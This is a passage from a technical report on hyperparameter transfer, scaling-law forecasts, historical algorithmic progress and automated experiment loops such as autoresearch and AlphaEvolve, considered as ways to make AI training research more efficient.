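Each batch is a sample of the training data, so each update contains some random error. These errors partly cancel, so over a whole run they add up to roughly the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. The formula keeps this total constant. Quadrupling the batch size cuts the number of steps needed for the same data to a quarter, so the learning rate doubles. Quadrupling the data at the same batch size quadruples the number of steps, so the learning rate halves.

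Complete(d)P also adjusts weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step and helps keep training stable. This table gives its rules for hidden layers under AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay. It uses the simplest of the depth rules that worked in Apple's tests.

| Change to the training run | Learning rate | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Width × 4 | ÷ 4 | × 4 |
| Depth × 4 (each block's contribution ÷ 4) | unchanged | unchanged |
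| Batch size × 4, same data | × 2 | × 2 |
| Data × 4, same batch size | ÷ 2 | ÷ 2 |

Suppose the large model is four times as wide and four times as deep as the proxy, with four times the batch size and 16 times the data. The learning rate falls by a factor of 4 for width, doubles for batch size and falls by another factor of 4 for data, so a proxy rate of 0.008 becomes 0.001. Weight decay doubles.

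In Apple's experiments, the best learning rates for longer runs followed the square-root rule almost exactly. But the experiments all used one dataset and one learning-rate schedule (the plan for changing the rate during training). Mlodozeniec and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Bjorck and colleagues, in which the learning rate fell with training length raised to a power between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on model size. The square root, a power of 0.5, is in the middle of that range, but for a run 100 times as long, the learning rate would fall by a factor of 4 with a power of 0.3 and by a factor of 25 with a power of 0.7.

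### Apple's test of separate settings for each module

Developers usually choose one base learning rate for the whole model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead tuned settings separately for 13 types of module, such as attention weights and embeddings. Including multipliers for different depths, they had 79 settings to choose, far too many to tune on a large model.

The search for per-module settings used a model with 50 million parameters, 1.6 billion tokens of training text, and a budget of 5,000 training runs. It took 6,730 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, though the first 3,168 hours produced 99% of the improvement. A separate search of 2,048 runs found the best settings shared across all modules. With those, the same model needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the loss it reached with per-module settings. Both sets of settings were then transferred to a run with about 600 times the compute,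 where the per-module settings were still faster, but only by a factor of 1.32.

The paper describes the large run inconsistently. Its main figure gives the numbers above, while its text describes a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 420 times the compute and a 27% speed-up. An appendix says the runs in the main figure had 7.2 billion parameters and 143 billion tokens, which would be roughly 13,000 times the compute of the small run. The gain clearly shrank, but how quickly is hard to determine.

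Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The transfer may have been imperfect because the proxy was too small to behave like the infinite-size limit. They have some evidence for this. When they tuned only the shared learning rate, a 58-million-parameter proxy gave a slightly worse rate for a 483-million-parameter model, while a 136-million-parameter proxy gave one with almost no penalty. Alternatively, separate settings may matter less in very large models.

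If the proxy was too small, automated researchers might recover some of the lost gain by searching at 136 million parameters. This would take about seven times as much compute, assuming that training data grew in proportion to the model. If large models benefit less from separate settings, no amount of searching on proxies would restore the gain. Testing this directly would require tuning the modules of a large model, which transfer is meant to avoid. Mlodozeniec and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct.

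The search also used far more compute than it saved. If the large run used 600 times the compute of a small one, the 5,000 small runs used as much as about eight large runs, while the better settings saved only about a quarter of one. A search like this saves compute overall if a developer reuses the settings many times or transfers them to a much larger run, as long as the gain doesn't shrink too much.

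### Longer training and weight decay

Hyperparameters are harder to transfer across training lengths than across model widths, partly because the amount of weight decay a model needs changes with training length. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research finding that transfer under muP works mainly early in training and lasts longer only if developers adjust the weight decay.

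By convention, weight decay rises with width to keep the learning rate times the weight decay constant. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) tests this convention when larger models also train on proportionally more data, so the number of steps grows with the square of the width. The best learning rate fell as width increased, which made transfer unreliable. Reducing weight decay with the square of the width would keep its total effect over a run constant, but there is no theoretical reason for that total to be the same at every width.

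Muon, an optimizer that many developers have adopted since 2025, has a similar problem. *Optimistic Dual Averaging Unifies Modern Optimizers* (2026) shows that its best weight decay falls as training gets longer, even when the width stays the same. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) lists three published rules for weight decay with Muon that contradict one another. For a model with four times the width, 16 times the parameters and 100 times the data, they give very different answers:

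| Weight decay proportional to | Change in weight decay |
|---|---|
| 1/data | ÷ 100 |
| 1/√(data × parameters) | ÷ 40 |
| 1/width | ÷ 4 |

None of the three covers training on the same data more than once. They also conflict with experiments in which larger models benefited from more weight decay.

These disagreements can substantially affect how much compute training takes. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) proposed reducing weight decay along with the learning rate during a run. In a test with Muon on a model of about 930 million parameters, this reached the same loss as the baseline in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000, or about 30% fewer. Both runs otherwise used the same settings, and both were very long for the model's size. Long runs need less weight decay, so some of the gain might disappear if the baseline's weight decay were tuned separately.

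The best learning-rate schedule also depends on the length of the run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared 4,842 schedules on a small model at five training lengths. The best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best schedule for a longer one. So a developer can't find the best schedule by choosing whatever looks best after each stage of training.

Learning rate transfer has little theoretical support for long runs. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) defines transfer as "fast" when reusing a small model's learning rate adds negligible loss compared with the difference in loss between the two model sizes. The paper proves that transfer is fast in a simple network with one trainable layer if the number of steps grows more slowly than the square root of the width. Quadrupling the width would then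 allow fewer than twice as many steps, whereas growing data in proportion to the model, as developers usually do with language models, takes 16 times as many. The proof doesn't cover that case, though transfer might still work there. It also compares only runs of equal length.

### Deeper models, small proxies and new data

In *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, Hou, Graham and Yurtsever (2026) tested muP on image models. They tuned a learning rate on CIFAR, a dataset of small images, using a proxy model with a width of 128 and 12 blocks. They then used that learning rate to train four larger models on ImageNet, a much bigger dataset, and compared the results with models tuned directly on ImageNet.

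| Model | Accuracy with muP transfer | Accuracy with direct tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 79.22% | 79.82% |
| ViT-B | 79.84% | 80.12% |
| Swin-T | 79.39% | 80.41% |
| Swin-B | 79.90% | 82.49% |

The first three models have a depth close to the proxy's and lost about a point or less. Swin-B, which has 18 blocks in one stage, lost 2.6 points. Hou and colleagues think the learning rate was too high for that stage. They propose a competing method and ran each ImageNet test only once, but the theory would predict a failure with depth, since muP has no rule for it. They didn't test whether a depth rule such as CompleteP's would have fixed the problem.

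A proxy can also be too small. Yang and colleagues found that transfer generally worked for language models with at least four layers, a width of about 256, a batch size of 32 and 5,000 training steps. Apple's results suggest that meeting the minimums for width and depth isn't always enough, because its small proxy, with four layers and a width of 512, still gave a slightly worse learning rate.

Changes in the data are harder to correct for. Yang and colleagues warn that settings may not carry over to different data or tasks. They also warn that transfer doesn't work well for settings that prevent overfitting (memorizing the training examples instead of learning general patterns), because these depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. The dataset can also matter for the competing method of Hou and colleagues. Their fixed learning-rate constant, which they chose using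 narrower models, caused large losses of accuracy on CIFAR at widths of 512 and above but worked on ImageNet at width 768. ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images, though it also differs in other ways, such as image resolution.

### Which settings still need large experiments

With hyperparameter transfer, developers can do most of the search for learning rates and initial weights on a small proxy model, as long as the large model resembles it and trains on similar data. Much of this benefit is already part of current practice. The hypothetical 100-day research cycle included only one full-scale run and no repeated runs for tuning, so automated researchers can't shorten the cycle by eliminating such runs.

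Automated researchers could make transfer work in more situations. Hou and colleagues argue that muP leaves tuning "relocated rather than removed", because each new architecture needs its own search on a proxy model. New components may also need new scaling rules. Mlodozeniec and colleagues had to derive one for a now-common component that shares its weights across parts of the attention layer. They also found an error in CompleteP's rule for one of Adam's minor settings. The error made their implementation fail a standard check, which involves training models of several widths for a few steps and seeing whether their internal values grow with width. Deriving and debugging these rules takes careful mathematics but little compute, so abundant research labor could speed it up a lot.

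Weight decay and schedules for very long runs are harder to transfer, because a short run on a small model doesn't reproduce the conditions that change their best values. Researchers can study long training on small models, which takes much less compute than a full-scale run but still requires many sequential steps. To find out whether a transferred setting was best for the large model, a developer would have to train that model again with other values.

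## Forecasting large training runs from small ones

Hyperparameter transfer gives a developer good settings for a large model, but it doesn't predict how well the model will perform. For that, developers use a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss to its size, data or training compute. They train a ladder of small models, fit a curve to the losses, and extend the curve to the compute of the large run. A common formula is:

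loss = E + A × C^(−b)

C is training compute. E is the loss floor, which no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable. A is the distance above the floor at C = 1, and b determines how fast that distance shrinks as compute grows. Suppose the smallest run has C = 1 and the fit gives E = 1.7, A = 2 and b = 0.1. The smallest model has a loss of 3.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the remaining distance to the floor, so the forecast loss for a run 10,000 times as large is 2.5.

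Researchers can also compare two recipes (combinations of model design, data and settings) by fitting a curve for each and choosing the recipe with the better forecast. They still have to do the full-scale run, but good forecasts could replace much of the medium-size testing, which takes 20 days of the hypothetical 100-day cycle. Good forecasts could also prevent mistaken full-scale runs.

### When a small test favors the wrong recipe

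Suppose recipe 1 has a loss of 2.0 × C^(−0.05) and recipe 2 has a loss of 2.1 × C^(−0.055), where C is compute as a multiple of the small run's and the floor is set to zero for simplicity. Recipe 2 starts out worse but improves faster. The curves cross where C^0.005 = 2.1/2.0, at about 17,300 times the small run's compute.

The table's last column gives recipe 2's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss. Microsoft AI calls this measure "efficiency gain".

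| Compute | Loss, recipe 1 | Loss, recipe 2 | Compute-equivalent gain of recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 2.100 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 1.589 | 1.630 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1.262 | 1.265 | 0.95 |
| 17,300 | 1.228 | 1.228 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.002 | 0.982 | 1.50 |

A researcher who ran only one small test would reject recipe 2, because recipe 1 reaches the same loss with 38% of the compute. But at a million times that size, recipe 1 would need 50% more compute than recipe 2 for the same loss. A ladder that extends to C = 100 would give the researcher some warning of this, because the difference in loss shrinks from 0.100 to 0.041.

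The point where the curves cross is much harder to predict than whether they are converging. Training runs that differ only in their random seed end with slightly different losses. In one set of runs in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which tests whether language models can forecast training results, the losses had a standard deviation of 0.006 nats (a standard unit of loss) across seeds. The measured difference between two runs is therefore typically off by about 0.0085 nats. An error of that size at C = 100 would move the predicted crossing to anywhere between about 3,000 and 290,000 times the small run's compute, even if the measurements at C = 1 were perfect. Researchers can reduce this error by repeating the small runs with several seeds, which takes little compute compared with a large run.

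### Errors in the fitted curve

The floor is hard to estimate from small models because their losses are still far above it, but leaving it out is worse. In a test on Pythia, a public family of language models, *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) found that a formula without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. When a formula does include a floor, *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that errors in the estimated floor and slope are linked. The forecast becomes less certain the further it extends beyond the ladder, and a change in the data or the training method can change the curve itself.

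Poor tuning is another source of error. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, the losses followed no visible law. With 64 combinations a rough law appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are harder to tune than larger ones. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Researchers who try only a handful of settings may therefore blame small models for errors that come from their own tuning. More thorough tuning suits automated researchers well, because it consists of hundreds of short runs, and a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU.

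Lourie and colleagues then used small models to revisit whether normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a model in a stable range, should go before or after each block's main computation. The field had taken nearly three years to settle this question. Researchers originally placed the layers after ("post-norm") but now usually place them before ("pre-norm"). The experiment used models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters and about as much compute as five training runs of a one-billion-parameter model. Pre-norm was easier to tune and had the better curve at the sizes tested.

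The forecast for much larger models depended on whether the two designs shared a floor. When each had its own, the fitted curves crossed and post-norm eventually won, but when both had the same floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise against choosing a design solely by its forecast loss, and they give more weight to results near the sizes tested. This advice is sensible, but it would also count against a design like recipe 2. The researchers also knew the right answer in advance, so the experiment is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about an open question.

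### How accurate loss forecasts have been

The most impressive recent forecast is for Delphi, a family of openly released language models. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the developers predicted the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. They registered the forecast before training the model, so they couldn't adjust the formula after seeing the result.

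Other tests include *InfoLaw* (2026), which forecasts losses for new mixtures of training data as well as for larger models, and *Predict before you train* (2026), which applies the method to models of particle collisions. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* revisits the training runs behind Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 study of how to divide compute between model size and data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) starts from very small models and includes runs that repeat their data many times.

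| Source | Models forecast | Error in the forecast loss |
|---|---|---|
| FriendliAI | one model with 25 billion parameters | under 0.2% |
| *InfoLaw* | up to 7 billion parameters, including new data mixtures | 0.15% on average, 0.96% at most |
| *Predict before you train* | five particle-physics models | 0.26% on average, 0.66% at most |
| *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* | 24 models above 4 billion parameters | 0.8% or 1.3% on average, depending on the formula |
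| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | 60 to 600 million parameters, from models of 14 and 30 million | typically about 8% |

Small errors in loss can correspond to large differences in compute. On recipe 1's curve, a 0.2% error in loss corresponds to a difference in compute of about 4%, a 1% error to about 22%, and an 8% error to more than a factor of four. An 8% error is also larger than the difference in loss between the two invented recipes at any size in the table, so forecasts that inaccurate would be little help in choosing between them unless both were wrong in the same direction.

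Accuracy also depends on the formula used to extrapolate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula predicted large models' losses poorly, and its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the small and large runs grew. All these forecasts assume that the large run trains without instabilities that appear only at scale.

Whitfill and Wu use x for the factor by which an experiment can be smaller than the largest runs and still be informative. The Delphi forecast suggests that x can be in the hundreds for predicting the loss of a settled recipe. It doesn't show that experiments that small can compare two competing recipes equally well.

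### Forecasting abilities

Developers care about loss mainly because models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Models trained on the same data to the same loss usually have similar abilities, even if their designs differ. Lourie and colleagues rely on this in *Small-Scale Experiments*, and they checked that it held for pre-norm and post-norm models. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, average accuracy on five benchmarks followed loss along a single curve, whether the models had trained on repeated or paraphrased text.

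If two model designs are trained on the same data, the one with the lower loss will probably also be the more capable one, so a researcher comparing them may not need to forecast their abilities. Predicting what a large model will be able to do is harder, because nobody has measured how loss relates to ability at losses no model has reached.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the others it jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and fell, or showed no clear trend. Trends on the same task could also differ between studies. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, improved smoothly in one study but rose and fell in another that used fewer answer choices and differed in other details. Some of this unpredictability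 may therefore come from how researchers measure abilities, and better measurement might remove it.

Loss is a less reliable guide when the training data change. To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure loss on the same text, and the choice of text can reverse the result. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two collections of web data, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a conversational question-answering test. RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code.

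Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested whether small models can be used to identify the best training data. They trained 1,050 models on 25 data recipes, with sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For each of the 300 pairs of recipes, they checked whether the recipe that scored higher with small models also scored higher at 1 billion parameters. With 150-million-parameter models, which take roughly 2% as much compute to train, it did about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

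Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes. Most of these first predicted loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. None led to better decisions than ranking models of a single size for the same compute. This weakens the case for the ladder, whose advantage is that it can detect curves that cross. Magnusson and colleagues infer that relatively few crossings affected their comparisons, although the measured curves crossed often and the team could rarely separate true crossings from noise. But the experiments stop at a billion parameters, so they can't show how often recipes change places over a 10,000-fold increase from 150-million-parameter models. The team also set hyperparameters by general rules instead of tuning them for each recipe, which may have made the curves noisier.

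Choosing a better measure of small models' performance improved forecasts more than fitting a better curve. A small model may get almost every hard question wrong, so its accuracy can't be used to judge the data it was trained on. But the probability it gives to the correct answer can rise long before it picks that answer. When Magnusson and colleagues measured small models by this probability, they predicted the better data recipe more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including two programming tests, with only 0.01% of the large model's compute. The change did not help with two mathematics tests. Abundant research labor could look for more measures like this, since researchers can test many of them on existing models.

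Post-training makes abilities harder to forecast, because it can change them substantially without changing the compute used in pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the level that the best models reach for a given amount of pretraining compute, instead of predicting one model's score.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning

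Much of post-training now consists of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve that levels off:

R = R0 + (Rmax − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the success rate on problems held out from training, R0 is its starting value and Rmax is its ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

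These curves can also cross. Suppose two methods both start at 30% with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches its halfway point at C = 1, while the second has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point at C = 3. At C = 1, the first method leads 40% to 37.5%. At C = 10, the second leads 53% to 48%. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that looked better with little compute did worse with more. Some of the changes they tested raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model reach it sooner.

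A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training a model with 8 billion parameters accurately predicted its performance at 100,000. For a larger model, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. These forecasts extend a run already under way, with the same model and data. They let a researcher stop a poor run early, but they save much less compute than a forecast from a run 300 times smaller.

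Later tests have had mixed results. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained models from two families and found that the reliability of such forecasts depended on the training problems and the subject of the test. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) made accurate forecasts over a hundredfold increase in compute in two video-game environments. The choice of measure again mattered, as Elo scores, which rate players by their results against each other, were much more predictable than average game scores. Forecasting the result of reinforcement learning from pretraining adds further errors. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that pretraining loss largely determined a model's initial success rate but was less informative about how fast the model would improve.

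### Improvements that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) searched the history of language models for evidence of how often real improvements behave like recipe 2. Ho and colleagues (2024) had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain from its individual parts.

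They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They measured how much more compute a transformer with 3.6 million parameters needed to reach the same loss without each improvement.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalization before each block instead of after | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of simple gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding (a way to represent word order) | 1.44 |
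| SwiGLU (a function applied inside each block) | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

They also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a total of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that modern components are designed to work together, so removing one hurts a modern network more than lacking it hurt the older one. If so, automated researchers can't predict the combined gain from a hundred changes by testing each separately and multiplying the results, and they have to test combinations too.

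Even with generous estimates from other research for the gains from data, tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and layers divided into experts, the total gain was 76-fold. Most of the 22,000-fold gain did not appear at this size.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of scales. The part of the loss above a floor of 1.9 fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. Because the exponents differ, the transformer's advantage grows with scale. It was 7.9-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one, and they extrapolate that it would be 352-fold at the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations. This comparison leaves out the improvement from better balancing model size and data.

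In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had concluded from experiments that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. The Chinchilla study corrected this in 2022, finding that size and data should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate the effect with one of Chinchilla's fitted formulas, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens:

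loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the two rules give very different models:

| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 2.22 |
| Chinchilla | 6 billion | 370 billion | 2.12 |

A developer following Kaplan's rule would need 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same loss as one following the Chinchilla rule. At 10^19 operations, the same calculation gives a gain of only about 1%, so a small test would have shown almost no benefit from the correction.

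Together, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for a gain of about 1,300 times. The improvements that don't grow with scale multiply this by 2.6, for a total of 3,360. Because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms, and by that measure the two improvements that grow with scale make up 88% of the total. Ho and colleagues' estimate is still 6.5 times as large as this reconstructed total.

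The total is very uncertain. The transformers in these ladders had only 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves still match the data at 10^16 operations. Better hyperparameters for the LSTM could also change its slope. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data and included no improvements made after 2023. The 88% share is more reliable than the total, because the two improvements accounted for most of the logarithmic gain in all of these checks.

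Past algorithmic progress may have depended on growing compute. A series of ever larger modern transformers becomes about 63% more efficient every year when measured against an LSTM, even if nobody invents anything new, but it doesn't improve at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. In a software-only intelligence explosion, the largest training runs couldn't keep growing like this, so historical rates of progress may overstate how fast software would improve.

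Gundlach and colleagues warn that important improvements may look modest in small experiments, and that some may even make small models worse. A developer who tests only at one small size would undervalue the first kind and discard the second. If many of the best ideas are like this, finding them will still require large experiments.

But Gundlach and colleagues used small models to find the difference in slope, and their final experiments took three days on eight older GPUs. The transformer was also already far better than the LSTM at the smallest sizes, so nobody would have discarded it. Later research traced Kaplan's error to choices such as not counting some parameters, so more careful analysis of small experiments might have found it sooner. Automated researchers could train a well-tuned series of models at increasing sizes for every promising idea, instead of running a single test.

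This works best for large differences in slope. The transformer's slope is about 40% steeper than the LSTM's, while recipe 2's is only 10% steeper than recipe 1's. Gundlach and colleagues found an even smaller difference between their modern transformer (0.093) and a version without several later improvements (0.089), and they treat it as negligible. If that difference is real, the value of those improvements would nearly double as compute grew from 10^16 operations to the 2023 level. But imperfect tuning could produce a difference that small, so a developer would need larger models to check it. A ladder also can't reveal a benefit that begins only above its largest model.

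## Automated search and the choice of experiments

Good forecasts let a developer learn more from each small run. Researchers can also save experimental compute by stopping poor runs early and by choosing better experiments. Software has been stopping poor runs for years, but choosing good experiments takes judgment, and AI systems have only recently become competitive with people at it.

### Successive halving

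Suppose a researcher has 64 combinations of hyperparameters to try on a model that takes 64 GPU-hours to train. Training all of them fully would take 4,096 GPU-hours. Successive halving trains every combination for one GPU-hour, drops the worse half, trains the rest to a total of two GPU-hours, drops the worse half again, and continues until one is left.

| Round | Combinations | Training reached by each (GPU-hours) | Added GPU-hours |
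|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 32 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
| 6 | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 1 | 64 | 32 |
| Total | | | 256 |

Early stopping cuts the search's compute to a sixteenth. Without it, 256 GPU-hours would be enough to train only four combinations. Early stopping doesn't shorten the longest run, though, because the winning combination still trains for 64 hours.

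Successive halving can drop a combination that starts slowly but would finish well. Suppose combination A has a loss of 2.6 + 0.4/√t after t hours and combination B has a loss of 2.4 + 0.8/√t. B is behind until hour 4, but by the end of a 64-hour run its loss is 2.50 and A's is 2.65. If B is in the worse half after one or two hours, the search drops it. Apple's experiments showed that learning-rate schedules can behave like this.

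A later method called Hyperband protects against this by running several searches that start with different lengths of training. A search that began with 16 combinations at four hours each would take another 192 GPU-hours, but it would not compare A with B until B had caught up.

These methods need very little intelligence, so developers can already get most of the benefit without automated researchers. They also determine only how long each candidate runs, and someone still has to supply the candidates.

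### Architecture search and random search

Neural architecture search automates the design of neural networks. In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to propose designs for another. The system trained an image classifier with each proposed design and measured its accuracy, then used reinforcement learning to make the first network more likely to propose accurate designs. One search trained 12,800 networks on 800 GPUs.

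Later methods used much less compute because they trained one large network that contained all the candidate designs, so the candidates could share weights instead of each training from scratch. But in 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search over the same designs, combined with stopping poor runs early, did at least as well as a leading method of this kind.

Part of the explanation is that sixty random picks have a 95% chance of including at least one design from the best 5% of the menu (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95), however large the menu is. Researchers had built these menus from components they already knew worked well, so a design in the best 5% was usually almost as good as the very best, and a cleverer search could add little. Good designs also often differed in performance no more than two training runs of the same design did, so a search could easily select a design because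 of a lucky run.

This history suggests that if people have already chosen a good set of options, automated researchers won't achieve much by searching it more cleverly. Larger gains have to come from ideas outside that set.

### Language models that edit code

A language model can write any code, so a search that uses one doesn't need a fixed menu of options. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, keeps a database of programs and their scores. In each round, it asks a language model to change a promising program from the database, and shows the model other good programs too. It then runs and scores the new program. The database keeps a varied set of the best programs so that the search doesn't converge on one approach too soon. Candidates first go through tests that need little compute, and only those that do well go on to tests that need more, much as in successive halving.

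AlphaEvolve's reported gains include mathematical results and faster low-level code for AI chips. All of them came from problems with an automatic score, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a simpler loop called autoresearch for training small language models. Garry's List describes three main files: one that never changes, one with the training code, and one with a person's instructions in plain text. An AI agent edits the training code, trains a small model for exactly five minutes and checks its score. It keeps the edit if the score improves, discards it otherwise, and starts again.

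Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that the agent tried 700 changes in two days and found 20 that helped. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tested the changes on a 12-layer model, and the gains added up when Karpathy combined the changes. The gains also carried over to a 24-layer model, where the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

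The changes held on a larger model, but that model was still tiny. It trains in about two hours on eight GPUs, while Microsoft AI's full-scale run used about 8,000. Karpathy's training program, nanochat, also makes it easier for changes to carry over, because it sets the width, learning rate and other settings automatically from the number of layers. The previous improvement to the record, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, came from people switching to a better dataset, which saved more time than the agent's 20 changes combined.

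Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the older field that includes architecture search. He replied that architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet. In an online discussion of hopechong's *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026), one commenter argued that Bayesian optimization, a statistical method for choosing which settings to try next, would have found most of the agent's changes much faster. The commenter gave no measurements. Comparing the two methods with the same number of runs would be the right test, as it was for architecture search.

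Earlier in the same discussion, someone asked Karpathy what the agent had done beyond tuning, and he described a second round of experiments in which he told it to look for ideas in a related project. The agent reduced the time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Some of this gain came from new architecture code, including an extra connection between layers. This went beyond tuning, although the agent had other people's ideas to draw on.

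Another commenter asked how five-minute runs could show whether a change helps in the long run. An edit might speed up early training but leave the model with a higher final loss, as combination A did. One suggestion was to fit a curve to each run to predict its final loss, and sometimes go back to candidates the loop had dropped.

### What later loops found

Researchers have since built many variants. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) adds a component that monitors each run and can stop it early. It also uses the results to train the agent that proposes the edits. *Athanor* (2026) applies the idea to post-training. Its agent writes its own data and training programs and runs several experiments at once.

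*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that its agents improved all three training recipes they started from. They did this by combining and transferring known techniques. They proposed nothing as structurally new as the original transformer, but hardly any human research does either.

Results on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, seem to conflict. Kirgis and colleagues cite a report by the company Prime Intellect in which agents beat its human baseline. But according to backlist's summary of *NanoGPT-Bench*, three coding agents mostly tuned hyperparameters and recovered only 9.3% of the progress that people had made over several months. Different budgets, or different access to published ideas, might explain the gap.

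Prime Intellect also removed its agents' accumulated changes one at a time to check which were useful. In one set of runs, a thorough round of pruning, with some retuning, improved the record by about 20 training steps because some of the changes were harmful. Any loop that keeps whatever seems to help will collect some useless changes. If 680 out of 700 edits do nothing, and each has a 1% chance of looking like an improvement, about seven will be kept by luck. Pruning took only about 5% of Prime Intellect's runs, so fixing the problem takes little compute on small models, but each check on a large model requires another compute-intensive run.

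*Rehearse* (2026) describes a problem that pruning doesn't solve. As a loop's successes accumulate, its judgment of what to try next becomes more committed and less reliable.

### Training a model to propose better experiments

One response is to train the judgment directly. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a 27-billion-parameter model to propose changes to training recipes. The obvious reward is the measured improvement from each proposal, but they calculate that testing 25,600 proposals on a 486-million-parameter model, at 45 GPU-hours each, would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost over $16 million.

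They therefore had another language model predict most of the gains from records of real experiments, and regularly ran some of the highest-rated proposals to correct that model. They then tested the trained model's proposals with real training runs on tasks kept out of its training. These are the results for ordinary language models, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text (a measure of loss).

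| Model making the proposals | Average improvement | Proposals that made the loss worse |
|---|---|---|
| Original 27-billion-parameter model | −7.9 | 70% |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.5 | 53% |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 experimental records | 6.2 | 30% |
| Trained 27-billion-parameter model | 17.1 | 39% |

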